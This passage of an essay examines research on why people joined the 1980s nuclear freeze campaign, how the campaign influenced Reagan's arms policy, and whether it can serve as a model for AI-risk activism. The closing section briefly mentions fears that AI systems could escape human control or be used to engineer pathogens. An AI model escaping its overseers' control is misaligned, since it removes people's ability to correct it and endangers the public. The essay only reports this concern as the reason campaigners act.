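People can act without feeling generally in charge of their lives. The survivalists built shelters and stored food, yet scored low on "internal locus of control", the belief that what happens to you depends mostly on what you do. The activists scored high on it, but the trait doesn't reliably predict activism in general. Schatz cites a 1983 review of 30 studies that compared it with social and political action. Nineteen found no relationship, five found the expected one, four found the opposite, and two had contradictory results.

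The activists and survivalists each had confidence in a particular remedy, as Witte's model would predict. The activists' remedy could reassure them less, since the missiles were still there after they signed a petition, and that may be why they were still worried. *The possibility of nuclear war*, a study of 116 adults, found that people who thought citizens could reduce the danger were also more distressed about it.

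Tyler and McGraw's results could also mean that people's actions shaped their beliefs. They compared people who had already acted. Someone who has spent a year building a shelter has a strong motive to believe that it would work, just as someone who has spent a year petitioning has a strong motive to believe that war is preventable. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance would predict the same results even if the two groups had started with identical beliefs.

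### A sense of duty

The activists blamed governments for creating the danger but thought citizens could and should prevent a war. The survivalists thought historical forces were responsible, not citizens or governments.

Believing that a campaign can succeed is different from believing that one should join it. A person may sign a petition that she thinks has little chance of success because she would be ashamed not to. Someone who thinks the campaign will probably succeed may still leave the work to others. His sense of efficacy gives him no selfish reason to join, but a sense of duty might persuade him.

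Darland (1985), in *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism*, surveyed 34 activists and 59 other people around East Lansing, Michigan. Answers to a statement about feeling obliged to support a cause "even if the probability of success is small" were more closely related to answers about injustice and people in distant countries than to answers about efficacy. This suggests that a sense of duty is distinct from a sense of efficacy, though Darland warned that the sample was too small for this kind of grouping of answers to be reliable.

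A sense of moral responsibility and confidence in tactics distinguished the peace activists in *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior*. They also distinguished environmental activists, so they were not specific to the nuclear threat. A 1985 study that Schatz cites combined the two beliefs in a single "Power" scale, which predicted people's intentions but could not show which belief made the difference. People may also come to feel more responsible after they join a campaign.

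### Confidence about what?

In 1986 Wolf, Gregory and Stephan published a test of Rogers's protection motivation theory on people's intentions to act against nuclear war. The theory's four parts held up fairly well. According to Fiske, people intended to do more if they thought nuclear war was both terrible and likely, if they thought political action worked, and if they felt capable of it themselves. She calls the correlation between political efficacy and intentions "substantial by social science standards". These results concern intentions, though, and it is much easier to intend to write to Congress than to do it.

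Studies of what people said they had done found a weaker relationship than this might suggest. Schatz reports a 1990 study by Kanofsky in which the correlation between individual efficacy and antinuclear behaviour was 0.31. With a correlation of that size, about 60% of the more confident half of people would also be in the more active half, compared with 40% of the less confident half.

Kanofsky also measured collective efficacy, which had almost the same correlation with behaviour (0.29). The two kinds of efficacy correlated with each other at 0.77, so people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other. Schatz suspected that the questions blurred the difference. Someone who agrees that "I can have an impact" may be thinking of what she could do with thousands of others. It is therefore unclear which belief the woman with the Massachusetts petition would need in order to act.

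The belief that your own actions can reduce the threat of nuclear war predicted activism more reliably than general confidence about politics did. Schatz calls this belief "nuclear efficacy", which is close to what health researchers call response efficacy. He lists eight studies that compared it with antinuclear activity. Five found the expected relationship, two had mixed results, and one found no relationship. Studies of general political efficacy were less consistent.

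Schatz then surveyed 390 students at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst. He asked some of them whether they personally could make a difference, and others whether anyone could. Students who thought they personally could reduce the threat of nuclear war had done more about it. Believing they could influence the government was a much weaker predictor of activism. When he worded the questions impersonally, beliefs about reducing the nuclear threat predicted activism no better than beliefs about influencing the government. A campaigner who convinces people that war is preventable may therefore still have to convince them that they personally can help prevent it.

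There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The students had done very little against nuclear war, averaging 1.38 on a scale from one ("never") to six. Many of the efficacy questions named the same acts as the activism questions, such as signing petitions, which makes a close relationship between the two sets of answers more likely. For political activism in general, the impersonal belief was the better predictor, contrary to what Schatz had expected.

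*The Correlates of Antinuclear Activism* (Fox-Cardamone, Hinkle and Hogue, 2000) later provided the clearest contrary evidence. It measured people's attitudes, their sense of efficacy and the support they expected from others, then gave them several opportunities to act. Only attitudes significantly predicted what people intended and what they did. Attitudes towards particular actions were stronger predictors than attitudes towards nuclear weapons, which may partly explain why the results differed from those of the earlier surveys. Someone who thinks petitions are useless will probably have a low opinion of signing one, so an effect of efficacy could appear in the analysis as an effect of attitude. But efficacy may also matter less than the earlier surveys implied.

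### What the experimenters controlled

An experiment can show the effects only of what the experimenter assigns at random. Two experiments on nuclear war included a measure of efficacy or a message about it, and an earlier study of smokers provides an example of a fuller test.

| Experiment | Assigned by the researchers | Only measured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition experiment, 1989 | Salience of nuclear war, personal risk | Efficacy | Signing a real petition |
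| McClenney and Neiss, 1989 | Frightening, efficacy-building or informational message | Gender, denial | Political action on arms control |
| Maddux and Rogers, 1983 | Essays on risk, on the benefits of quitting, and on the ability to quit | Smokers' intentions | Intention to quit |

In the petition experiment, Janet Schofield and a colleague tested 111 students, varying how salient nuclear war was and how much personal risk it seemed to pose. They measured the students' sense of efficacy, then offered them a petition for disarmament by both superpowers. Schatz reports that students with a stronger sense of nuclear efficacy were more likely to sign, while general political efficacy made no significant difference.

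Signing the petition can't have created a belief that the students already held. But the researchers did not decide which students would be confident, so the confident ones may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as disliking nuclear weapons more or having signed petitions before.

McClenney and Neiss (1989) came closer to a proper test, because they tried to raise people's sense of efficacy. They gave each person a message meant to frighten them, one meant to make them feel effective, or one that only informed them. Men who received the frightening message were less likely to act than men who received either of the others, while women who received it were more likely to act. McClenney and Neiss attributed this to men learning, as they grow up, to respond to fear in a "macho" way.

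If that finding is right, a study that ignores gender could miss it. Suppose 30% of both men and women act after the informational message. If the frightening one raises this to 40% among women and lowers it to 20% among men, an audience with equal numbers of each will still average 30%, and the frightening message will seem to have had no effect. The meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues partly supports the finding, since fear appeals worked better on audiences with more women. But it did not find that fear appeals made men less willing to act, and sex differences found in a single experiment often fail to replicate. The macho explanation also sounds as if someone thought of it after seeing the data.

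The more important result for campaigners is that McClenney and Neiss, in their summary, claim no advantage for the efficacy message over plain information. Fuld and Nevin had argued that teaching people about the nuclear threat would probably fail without an effort to build their sense of personal efficacy. This experiment gives that advice little support. A single efficacy message may have been too weak to change how powerful people felt, or the informational message may have given them enough to act on.

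The related dissertation, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, adds a statistical model in which a sense of power over political events, along with denial, affected people's intentions. But this part of the work relied on self-reports. The data are consistent with a sense of power leading to intentions, but they don't show that giving people this sense would make them act.

Maddux and Rogers avoided this problem by giving smokers different essays about their ability to quit. They could therefore say that the essays caused the change in intentions. Smoking was also an easier subject, since quitting does not depend on what two governments do.

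### Did acting come first?

Activism may itself make people confident, and some surveys measured efficacy partly by asking about the experience of activism. Darland's efficacy scale included the statement that "it feels good to publicly express what I believe in". People who have never marched or spoken at a meeting can only guess whether that is true of them. The scale had a correlation of 0.50 with activism, but some of that probably reflects what activists had learned from being active.

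Schatz ran a small test of whether recalling one's own activism makes one feel more effective. Some of his students reported their activities before answering the efficacy questions, and others did so afterwards. The order made almost no difference to how effective they said they felt. But most of the students had hardly any activism to recall, so experienced activists might have responded differently.

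The movement could have run a better test. A local freeze group with more volunteers than it needed could have picked half of them at random to canvass with petitions for a month and asked the rest to wait. If the canvassers felt more effective than the rest at the end of the month, the canvassing would be the likely reason. Fiske's review describes no such test.

Confidence and action could also reinforce each other, as they did for the hypothetical volunteer in Vermont. A survey taken after her town meeting would show that she was much more confident than a neighbour who stayed at home, though the difference that got her started may have been small. This would help campaigners, who find it much easier to get a signature than to change someone's view of how government works.

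### People who were political already

Fiske notes that antinuclear activists tended to take part in other kinds of politics too, and she thought people who had been active before would be the most likely to join. Years of campaigning for schools or candidates could make people confident of their influence. It would also put them on mailing lists and among friends who would ask them to join the freeze. They might then be both confident and active even if their confidence had little to do with why they joined.

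Darland's figures show that this is a serious possibility. Antinuclear activism correlated more strongly with conventional political participation (0.65) than with efficacy (0.50). Darland's scales had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another. If efficacy and conventional participation were related to that degree, the correlation between efficacy and antinuclear activism would fall from 0.50 to about 0.28 among people who were equally active in ordinary politics. If we split both measures at the midpoint again, about two-thirds of the confident half would be in the more active half before adjusting for conventional participation, and about 59% after.

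Even 0.28 may be too high for the general population. More than a third of Darland's sample were activists, recruited from groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, and oversampling people at the extremes makes relationships look stronger. The activists were also, on average, nine years older than the comparison group and had two more years of education. The comparison group was mostly students, who had had less time to join such groups.

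Schatz also found that students who had voted in the last presidential election were more active on nuclear war, the environment and university funding than those who had not, with average scores of 1.63 and 1.44. The gap is small, but it is consistent with some people simply being more political than others.

One result does not fit this explanation well, though. If a general habit of political activity accounted for everything, a belief in one's political influence in general should predict antinuclear activism about as well as a belief in one's influence over nuclear war. It did not in the petition experiment, or when Schatz asked students about their personal influence. People who had already worked against nuclear weapons might have acquired the more specific belief that way, but then the relevant habit would be antinuclear work, not political activity in general. Most likely, a sense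 of efficacy about nuclear war had some effect of its own on whether people acted, but a smaller one than the raw comparisons suggest.

A sense of efficacy also explains who joined the freeze better than it explains when they joined, because a lifelong habit of political activity can't have begun between 1980 and 1982. Reagan's rhetoric could have alarmed the whole country but mostly mobilized people who already thought they could do something about the nuclear threat.

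### Does fear without efficacy backfire?

Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find the backfire that Witte's model predicts, but scholars are still arguing about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a recent dispute in which Kok and colleagues argued that fear appeals work only in rare cases, and several other researchers replied. Among health organisations, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

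The disagreement over fear appeals is partly about which outcomes count as success. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions and led people to look for information. Only one of the studies measured what people did. Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and the fear appeal made no difference to how many got vaccinated. Leventhal's Yale seniors had responded to a frightening message about tetanus by getting the shot, so fear doesn't reliably lead people to get vaccinated, even with the same vaccine.

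Frightening messages sometimes backfire. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* says that fear appeals work overall but can provoke denial or inattention, especially in the people who most need to act. It also suggests that the risk may be greater when people feel unable to follow the advice. In an experiment, Nyhan and colleagues showed parents pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, the pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Feeling powerless probably doesn't explain this, because most parents can easily get a child vaccinated. The pictures may instead have made parents more anxious about anything to do with children and disease.

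Studies that always give people a remedy can't show whether leaving it out does harm. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, for instance, cites a meta-analysis in which health messages based on Witte's model, which include a remedy, had positive effects on behaviour. There is little evidence that presenting the threat alone is generally harmful. The closest to such evidence in the nuclear studies is the result for men in McClenney and Neiss's experiment, but the women in that experiment showed the opposite effect.

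### From vaccines to petitions

Fear appeals seem to work better for actions people take once than for those they have to keep up, according to *Misinformation lingers in memory*. Signing a petition, like getting vaccinated, takes a few minutes and is done once. If the finding carries over to politics, a frightening talk should be better at getting people to sign at the door than at keeping them as volunteers for two years. The freeze did collect far more signatures than volunteers, but so does almost every campaign, because signing is easier.

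Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.29. If the whole audience's willingness to take a political action shifted by that full amount, participation would rise from 10% of people to about 16%, or from 1% to about 2%. With the much smaller average of 0.06 that Bigsby and Albarracín found for environmental messages, 1% would become about 1.2%.

Even these small differences would matter to a campaign with a large audience. Among 100 million television viewers, the first estimate would mean about a million extra people and the second about 170,000. A campaigner planning another broadcast like *The Day After* would have been wise to count on only the smaller number.

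## Whether the freeze campaign changed government policy

The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted a nuclear freeze, and both kept building new weapons during the campaign. But the campaign may have changed policy in other ways. Five and a half years after the rally in Central Park, the two countries signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles, and many veterans of the movement think they helped bring it about. Whether the people who joined were right to believe they could make a difference is a separate question.

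### What Congress passed

The campaign had planned to organise locally for several years before going to Congress, but according to Cortright, politicians introduced their own resolutions and the campaign had little choice except to support them. In August 1982 the House rejected the freeze by voting, with a margin of two, to adopt a substitute from William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*, 1982). The substitute also favoured a freeze, but only after both countries had sharply reduced their forces to equal levels (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Reagan had endorsed a similar proposal. A representative could therefore vote against the campaign and still tell constituents that he had voted for a freeze.

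The following spring, on May 4, 1983, the House voted 278 to 149 for a resolution calling for "an immediate, mutual, and verifiable freeze", according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983). But the text also required the two sides' overall nuclear capabilities to stay equal, and it exempted submarines. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that just before the final vote, Reagan's supporters added a condition that the freeze would lapse unless reductions followed within a set time. Illinois Issues (1983) judged that the result neither endorsed Reagan's policy nor totally repudiated it. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan called the resolution "greatly improved" but still refused to support it. The resolution was not binding, and the Senate voted the freeze down in October.

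On May 24 the same House approved money for the MX missile by 239 to 186 (Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123* (1983)). The majorities for the freeze and the missile add up to 517 in a House of 435 seats, so at least 80 members must have voted for both, even though a freeze would have banned the missile. Some of them may have wanted the MX to bargain with. For others, a non-binding resolution was probably an easy way to satisfy the voters who had approved the freeze in referendums.

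### The 1984 election

All the major Democratic candidates for president endorsed the freeze, including the nominee, Walter Mondale. Reagan beat him by 59% to 41% and won 49 states. Maar thinks the defeat did "irreparable damage" to the campaign. Cortright accepts that the campaign lost momentum but thinks its decline has been overstated, because SANE and other groups kept gaining members. He ran SANE, so he knew the figures, but membership doesn't measure crowds or ballot victories, and the movement had no more of those on the scale of 1982.

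The 1984 election result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the freeze. Polls in 1983 found about 72% in favour. If voters felt the same in 1984, then even if every Mondale voter supported the freeze, 31% of the electorate supported it and voted for Reagan. That is more than two-fifths of the freeze's supporters. These Reagan voters must have cared more about something else or believed that Reagan now wanted much the same thing as they did.

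Reagan's strategists acted on that belief. According to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Richard Wirthlin, who drafted the re-election plan, recalled that the campaign saw public fear of nuclear war as "a huge vulnerability" and considered Mondale "within striking distance" for much of the summer. In September Reagan gave a conciliatory speech at the United Nations, and four days later he received the Soviet foreign minister at the White House. Randy Kehler, the freeze campaign's coordinator, remarked that the Reagan of 1984 "was quite different" from the Reagan of 1980. If he was right, the movement lost its best issue because it had helped to change Reagan.

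### What the White House documents show

Cortright, Maar and Wittner all argue that the movement influenced policy, as does the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf in a 1998 book on protest and American arms control. Their best evidence is what officials wrote at the time and admitted later. William Clark, the national security adviser, worried in internal memoranda about the "accelerating growth of anti-nuclear sentiment". In the spring of 1982 the White House set up a group, chaired by Robert McFarlane, to counter the freeze. McFarlane told Wittner that he ordered officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies to visit the country's fourteen largest media markets. Each had to make at least four trips in thirty days and speak to four kinds of audience on every trip, including a college and a drive-time radio show. The effort lasted about a year.

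The administration clearly took the movement seriously, but its publicity drive was meant to defeat the movement and involved no concessions. Clark also sent Reagan a memorandum titled *Soviet Influence in the Freeze Movement*, which revisited the president's claim that there was "plenty of evidence" of foreign involvement.

In *The SDI*, Santese (2023) uses the group's own papers and gives better evidence of a concession. The group aimed to persuade "Americans whose anxieties are heightened by this movement" that Reagan's policies would do more to prevent a nuclear holocaust. To do this, Reagan needed a policy to show them. On May 9, 1982, sixteen months after taking office, he announced his proposal for strategic arms reduction talks in a speech at Eureka College in Illinois. He had wanted to complete his arms build-up before negotiating, and Santese concludes that pressure from the public,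 Congress and the allies forced him to move sooner.

Reagan's language had already changed. Wittner traces his statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" to a radio address on April 17, 1982, five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution, though many people remember it from his 1984 address to Congress. Reagan also told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." In July 1982 Terry Dolan, a conservative organiser, complained that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration".

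Judging by the dates and the documents, the freeze movement very probably softened Reagan's rhetoric and brought forward his offer of talks. The record is incomplete, since the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021) lists three documents from April 1982 that archivists withheld, including a memorandum from Clark about the freeze. It is harder to say whether the movement changed the terms the United States would accept, because a government can open talks to calm the public and offer something it expects the other side to refuse.

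Some officials thought the administration proposed the zero option in November 1981 to make missile talks with the Soviet Union fail. Thomas Graham of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said the aim was to "make sure that those negotiations did not succeed". Others denied this, but all the officials Wittner cites linked the proposal to antinuclear feeling, which was mainly European. According to Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, West European leaders were already pressing for missile talks in early 1981, when Reagan's first national security adviser, Richard Allen, resisted what he called "blackmail". Santese finds that the White House worried little about the American movement until 1982. If protesters deserve any credit for the zero option, it belongs to those who marched in Europe.

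### Fewer missiles

Congress could affect weapons more directly because it controlled the money. In December 1982 it refused to pay for immediate production of the MX. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history and credited the freeze with stimulating it, though they noted that Congress had only delayed the money. Congress released funds the following May but eventually paid for only 50 of the 200 missiles the administration wanted. The other 150 would have carried 1,500 warheads.

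The freeze campaign shares credit for this success. Cortright describes a separate Campaign to Stop the MX, which lobbied for five years and also helped defeat a plan to move the missiles around Utah and Nevada. The Air Force still hadn't settled on how to base the missiles when the House voted in May 1983, which gave members who didn't care about the freeze a reason to hesitate. Congress might well have cut the programme without the freeze campaign, though perhaps by less.

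The cuts also affected the negotiations. McFarlane said the administration could not get money for weapons without political support, which required an arms control policy "worthy of the name". George Shultz, the secretary of state, thought the difficulty of deploying land-based missiles was a reason to push for an agreement with Moscow. This is the most convincing explanation of how the freeze campaign could have contributed to a treaty. Campaigners worried members of Congress, who withheld money, and officials who could not build all the missiles they wanted became more interested in limiting Soviet missiles.

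### Strength, Gorbachev and Reagan himself

George H. W. Bush gave the opposite account in 1992: "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd." He credited "peace through strength". Supporters of this view can point out that NATO deployed its missiles in 1983 despite enormous protests. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks but later returned, and in 1987 it signed a treaty close to what Reagan had proposed in 1981. As critics had warned, a freeze in 1982 would have left NATO with nothing to trade. On this account, the protests made a treaty harder to get because they gave Moscow reason to hope that NATO would give up its missiles for nothing.

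This is a strong argument against the freeze proposal but a weaker explanation of why Moscow signed. Wittner replies that former Soviet leaders, including Mikhail Gorbachev, have denied that American military power intimidated them. They would be unlikely to admit it if it had. But the American missiles had been arriving for more than a year before Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and they had not produced an agreement.

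The change of Soviet leader fits the dates better than either protest or military strength. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons, and that October he and Reagan nearly reached a sweeping agreement at their Reykjavik summit. The Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* credits Gorbachev with helping to start the reductions that cut the two countries' combined warheads from a peak of about 60,000 in 1986 to about 8,000 in 2018.

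The antinuclear movement also appears to have had some influence on Gorbachev. Physicians had unusual access to the Soviet leadership through Brezhnev's doctor, Evgueni Chazov. *Seismic Impact* (Reed, 2024) includes Bernard Lown and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War among the influences on Gorbachev's reformist advisers. History News Network quotes Gorbachev as saying that his new thinking had absorbed the demands of "the movements of physicians, scientists, and ecologists".

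Gorbachev's private remarks are better evidence than his public ones, because politicians like to flatter movements in public. Until 1987 he had refused to settle the dispute over medium-range missiles unless Reagan also limited his missile-defence programme. Notes of a Politburo meeting that February record him telling colleagues that they should drop this condition, and that doing so would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". He may have been using public opinion to persuade his colleagues to take a step he wanted for other reasons. Still, the remark suggests that protest helped to produce that year's treaty on medium-range missiles. But much of that protest had taken place in Europe, where the missiles were, and the freeze campaign was well past its peak by 1987. A few doctors who could talk to Soviet officials may have done more for the treaty than the mass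 rally in Central Park.

Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons also weakens the case that the movement changed policy. He wanted to meet a Soviet leader, and he welcomed Gorbachev's proposal for abolition, to the dismay of his officials. Wittner accepts that Reagan was more open to disarmament than many people realised. But a president who wants an agreement still has to overrule officials who do not. Shultz warned Reagan after the 1984 election that Congress would not support key weapons "without meaningful negotiations", and according to Wittner, Reagan responded by reining in the hardliners. Public pressure could have mattered by strengthening officials who already wanted negotiations.

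### A rival promise of safety

On March 23, 1983, a week after the House began debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative. He presented it as a hopeful vision of the future and asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

Santese reads the speech as part of the White House's effort to take over the movement's language. The timing fits, since Reagan faced votes on both the freeze and the MX. But the announcement surprised some of his own staff, which is odd if it came from a plan that several departments had worked on. It may have been Reagan's own idea, with the political benefits secondary.

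Whatever the motive for the proposed missile shield, the freeze campaign found it hard to answer. Activists said that the shield would start an arms race in space and wreck arms control, but it was only a research project, so there were no missiles to blockade and no base near anyone's town. The campaign put warnings in its fact sheets but organised no public events specifically about the shield that year. Gallup last asked about the freeze in September 1984, and pollsters moved on to asking about missile defence.

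Reagan's promise of a missile shield also required much less of people. Freeze supporters had to count on Congress, the president and Moscow, while believers in the shield had only to trust American engineers. Many scientists doubted that it could work, but voters who found it plausible gained response efficacy, the belief that a response to the threat would work, without having to do anything.

If the freeze movement did push Reagan to announce the Strategic Defense Initiative, it influenced policy, but in a direction campaigners hated. His refusal to limit the programme then helped to block an agreement at Reykjavik.

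### Reagan's reaction to *The Day After*

Some writers trace Reagan's change of course to the 1983 television film *The Day After*. The Nation's *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality* calls the film "a turning point for foreign policy". Craig (2023), in a work also titled *The Day After*, more cautiously attributes "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy" to the events of that autumn, including the film.

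Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David on October 10, six weeks before the public did. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day says that the film "left me greatly depressed". People who credit the film with influencing him usually quote those words, but less often mention his conclusion that the country must do everything possible to keep a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war, which he already believed before he saw the film. In a second *Diary Entry* (1983), from November 18, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to "take it over" by presenting it as a reason to continue his existing policy. Gizmodo therefore concludes that he thought the film validated his policy.

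Reagan's diary is good evidence of how he felt on the evening he saw the film, but poor evidence of what influenced him over the following months. The film may have made the danger more vivid to him, but he had said eighteen months before he saw it that a nuclear war could not be won, and had talked in March about eliminating the weapons. Jack Matlock, who wrote Reagan's conciliatory speech of January 1984, recalled that when he joined the White House staff some months before the speech, he was told that "the president's decided it's time to negotiate with the Soviets".

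The entry for November 18 also contains two other possible causes. Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them the United States had no such intention, and he and Shultz discussed setting up channels to Moscow. The same day he attended a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war, which he called "a most sobering experience". That September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and in early November some Soviet officials seem to have feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a real attack. Historians disagree about how serious that alarm was. Either way, fear of an accidental war gave Reagan a reason to talk to the Soviets that was unrelated to petitions or television.

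### Would it have happened anyway?

Every president since Kennedy had negotiated with Moscow about nuclear weapons, so Reagan would probably have done so eventually even without the freeze movement. The movement's main effect on the 1982 offer of talks was therefore to bring it forward. Its effect on the 1987 treaty must have been smaller, because the treaty depended on many other people.

An online forum post about protests against various technologies estimates that the freeze protests raised the probability of Reagan's shift by 20 to 40 percentage points, and that of the treaties that followed by 5 to 15. If Reagan had a 50% chance of changing course without the protests, the first estimate implies a 70% to 90% chance with them. An earlier version of the post assumed that the shift was certain once people had protested, until a reader pointed out that an event can happen without having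 been certain. The figures are one person's judgement and cannot be tested. The author spent only a few hours on each case and had taken part in protests about AI. The estimated effect on the treaties is much smaller than the effect on Reagan's shift, which is consistent with the evidence.

On the lowest of these figures, a million campaigners together raised the chance of the treaties by five percentage points, or one in 20 million per campaigner. Whether that was worth a volunteer's time depends on how much the treaties reduced the risk of war, which is unknown. Volunteers in 1982 also could not have known about Gorbachev. They had to judge from what they could see, which was a deadlocked Congress and a president who had begun to sound like them. They could reasonably believe that together they could influence the government, though they had much less reason to expect a freeze.

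### When a partial success ends the pressure

The earlier campaign against nuclear testing won a treaty and then collapsed, as Boyer (1984) describes in *From Activism to Apathy*. The Senate approved a ban on above-ground tests in September 1963. The following spring, the Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds, attracted 25 delegates and disbanded. The share of Americans who named war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965. Testing continued underground, and the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before.

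The treaty's "appearance of progress" is only part of one of Boyer's five explanations, so it does not by itself show that campaigners should refuse half measures. People also stopped seeing mushroom clouds on the news, heard a great deal about cheap nuclear power, and left strategy to experts who assured them that deterrence was stable. Then the Vietnam War drew attention away from nuclear weapons. In a 1969 poll, 63% listed Vietnam among the country's main problems and 2% listed nuclear war. The war can explain only part of the student group's collapse, however, because the major escalation came in February 1965, almost a year after the collapse.

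Boyer also concedes that people had some reason to relax. Relations with Moscow had improved and war looked less likely. The treaty had also given people much of what they wanted by removing the danger that frightened many of them most, radioactive fallout in their children's milk.

The freeze campaign lost momentum without winning a treaty. Reagan's milder language, offer of talks and promise of a missile shield may have reassured people, as the test ban had. But high-school seniors reported as much worry about nuclear war in 1986 as in 1984, so if they were typical, reassurance can't fully explain the decline. The defeats in the Senate and at the polls probably discouraged people who were still worried.

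Some campaigners continued, and at their 1985 conference they adopted a smaller demand, a "quick freeze" in which Congress would stop funding the development of nuclear weapons. In 1986 the House urged Reagan to seek an end to all nuclear tests, against his administration's strategy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*. Cortright dates the eventual vote to cut off money for testing to the negotiations with Gorbachev, but Congress did not suspend tests by law until 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up. Mark Hatfield, who had introduced the freeze resolution with Kennedy ten years earlier, was one of the law's sponsors.

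## The case for taking the freeze as a model for warnings about AI

Campaigners who warn about AI have drawn on the history of the nuclear threat since at least 2023, often by referring to *The Day After*. They fear that companies will build AI systems more capable than people and lose control of them, or that someone will use one to make a weapon such as an engineered pathogen. The best argument for taking the freeze as their model is that this danger puts ordinary people in much the same position as the missiles did. They can't protect their families from the worst of it, and only a few governments and companies can remove it.

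### Nowhere to dig

A household could prepare for some AI disasters. Cash and stored food would help a family through a cyberattack on the banks, and staying at home might protect it from a pathogen for a while. Neither would help much if people permanently lost control of systems that could outthink them. Nuclear fallout becomes much less dangerous while a family waits in a trench, but there is no reason to expect an AI system to do so. Some people in the industry may be preparing anyway. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on social media and AI, claimed in a podcast interview that some of the people who promise abundance from AI are "building bunkers" (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026).

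Very few companies build the most capable AI systems, because training one takes enormous, expensive computing clusters. Most of these companies are in the United States, with China some way behind. A citizen who wants them to stop has to work through other people, as freeze supporters did, so research on petitions is a better guide than research on tetanus shots.

Climate change is a more familiar model than the freeze, and Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that some AI safety activists want to borrow from the climate campaign, though others disagree. The climate model fits AI less well because most people help to cause climate change by driving, flying and heating their homes. A campaigner can ask them to drive less, and a government that wants to cut emissions has to change what millions of people do. People pay for AI products too, and a big enough boycott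 would cost the companies money. But a handful of companies could stop training more capable systems without any household changing its habits, just as two governments could have stopped building missiles.

### Borrowing the film

Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin used *The Day After* in an early 2023 talk to heads of institutions and media organisations. The web page for the talk, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), recommends the film and the panel discussion that followed it. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Harris played a clip of the panel and called it an example of "a democratic debate" about the future. He did not want "five people at five companies" to make the decision about AI for everyone. Raskin imagined a televised discussion between the heads of the AI companies, safety experts and civic groups. Such a discussion would be worth having, but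 the 1983 panel was less spontaneous than they suggested, since the White House had helped to set it up.

Harris and Raskin made a modest demand. Harris wanted companies to slow the release of AI systems to the public, and said, "This is not about stopping the research." He compared public release to testing nuclear weapons above ground. After the 1963 treaty, testing continued underground, and a company that released fewer systems could similarly go on building them in private. Slower release would give people some protection from scams and from chatbots that give children bad advice, which were among the harms Harris and Raskin described. It would give them much less protection if a company lost control of a system it had not released.

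In March 2026 a documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, opened in American cinemas, with Harris and Raskin among its interviewees. In the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"* (2026), Raskin says he and Harris have wanted "a Day After for AI" since the 2023 talk. Daniel Kwan, one of the producers, says they couldn't simply copy the earlier film because nuclear war has "one basic worst case scenario" to show an audience, whereas with AI "you could make a million movies". The filmmakers instead followed one of the directors, who was expecting his first child, as he questioned people who feared AI, people who were excited about it, and the heads of three AI companies.

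Unlike *The Day After*, *The AI Doc* gave its viewers something to do. Its last part lists ways to get involved, and the Center for Humane Technology's *"The AI Doc" Opens Friday* (2026) asked people to bring their friends, use a discussion guide and join the Human Movement. These steps are easy and people take them together, which Sandman and Valenti would have liked. But the movement's stated aim of "a more humane AI future" doesn't identify a decision that anybody could make or refuse, so members would find it hard to tell a year after joining whether they were getting what they had asked for.

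Harris and Raskin also credit *The Day After* with more than the evidence supports. Harris says it "crystallized a mass movement against nuclear weapons", but the Central Park rally took place 17 months before the broadcast, and researchers found no measurable change in what viewers wanted the government to do. His further comment that the film "wasn't the magic bullet" is better supported. In the podcast interview he repeated a story that the White House sent the film's director a note after the Reykjavik summit, saying the film had helped make the summit possible. Even if the story is true, a gracious note is weak evidence of why Reagan negotiated.

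Others have looked to this history for help with newer technologies. StarTalk's *How Storytelling Prevented Nuclear War* features Nicholas Meyer, who directed *The Day After*, and asks whether there is a film somebody has to make today. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists looks for lessons that the campaign against autonomous weapons could take from the antinuclear movement. Inkstick's *Strangelove Days* notes that the freeze, unlike the film, "gave people something to do about their fears". This makes the freeze the better model, even though the film is easier to imitate.

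### Asking for a halt

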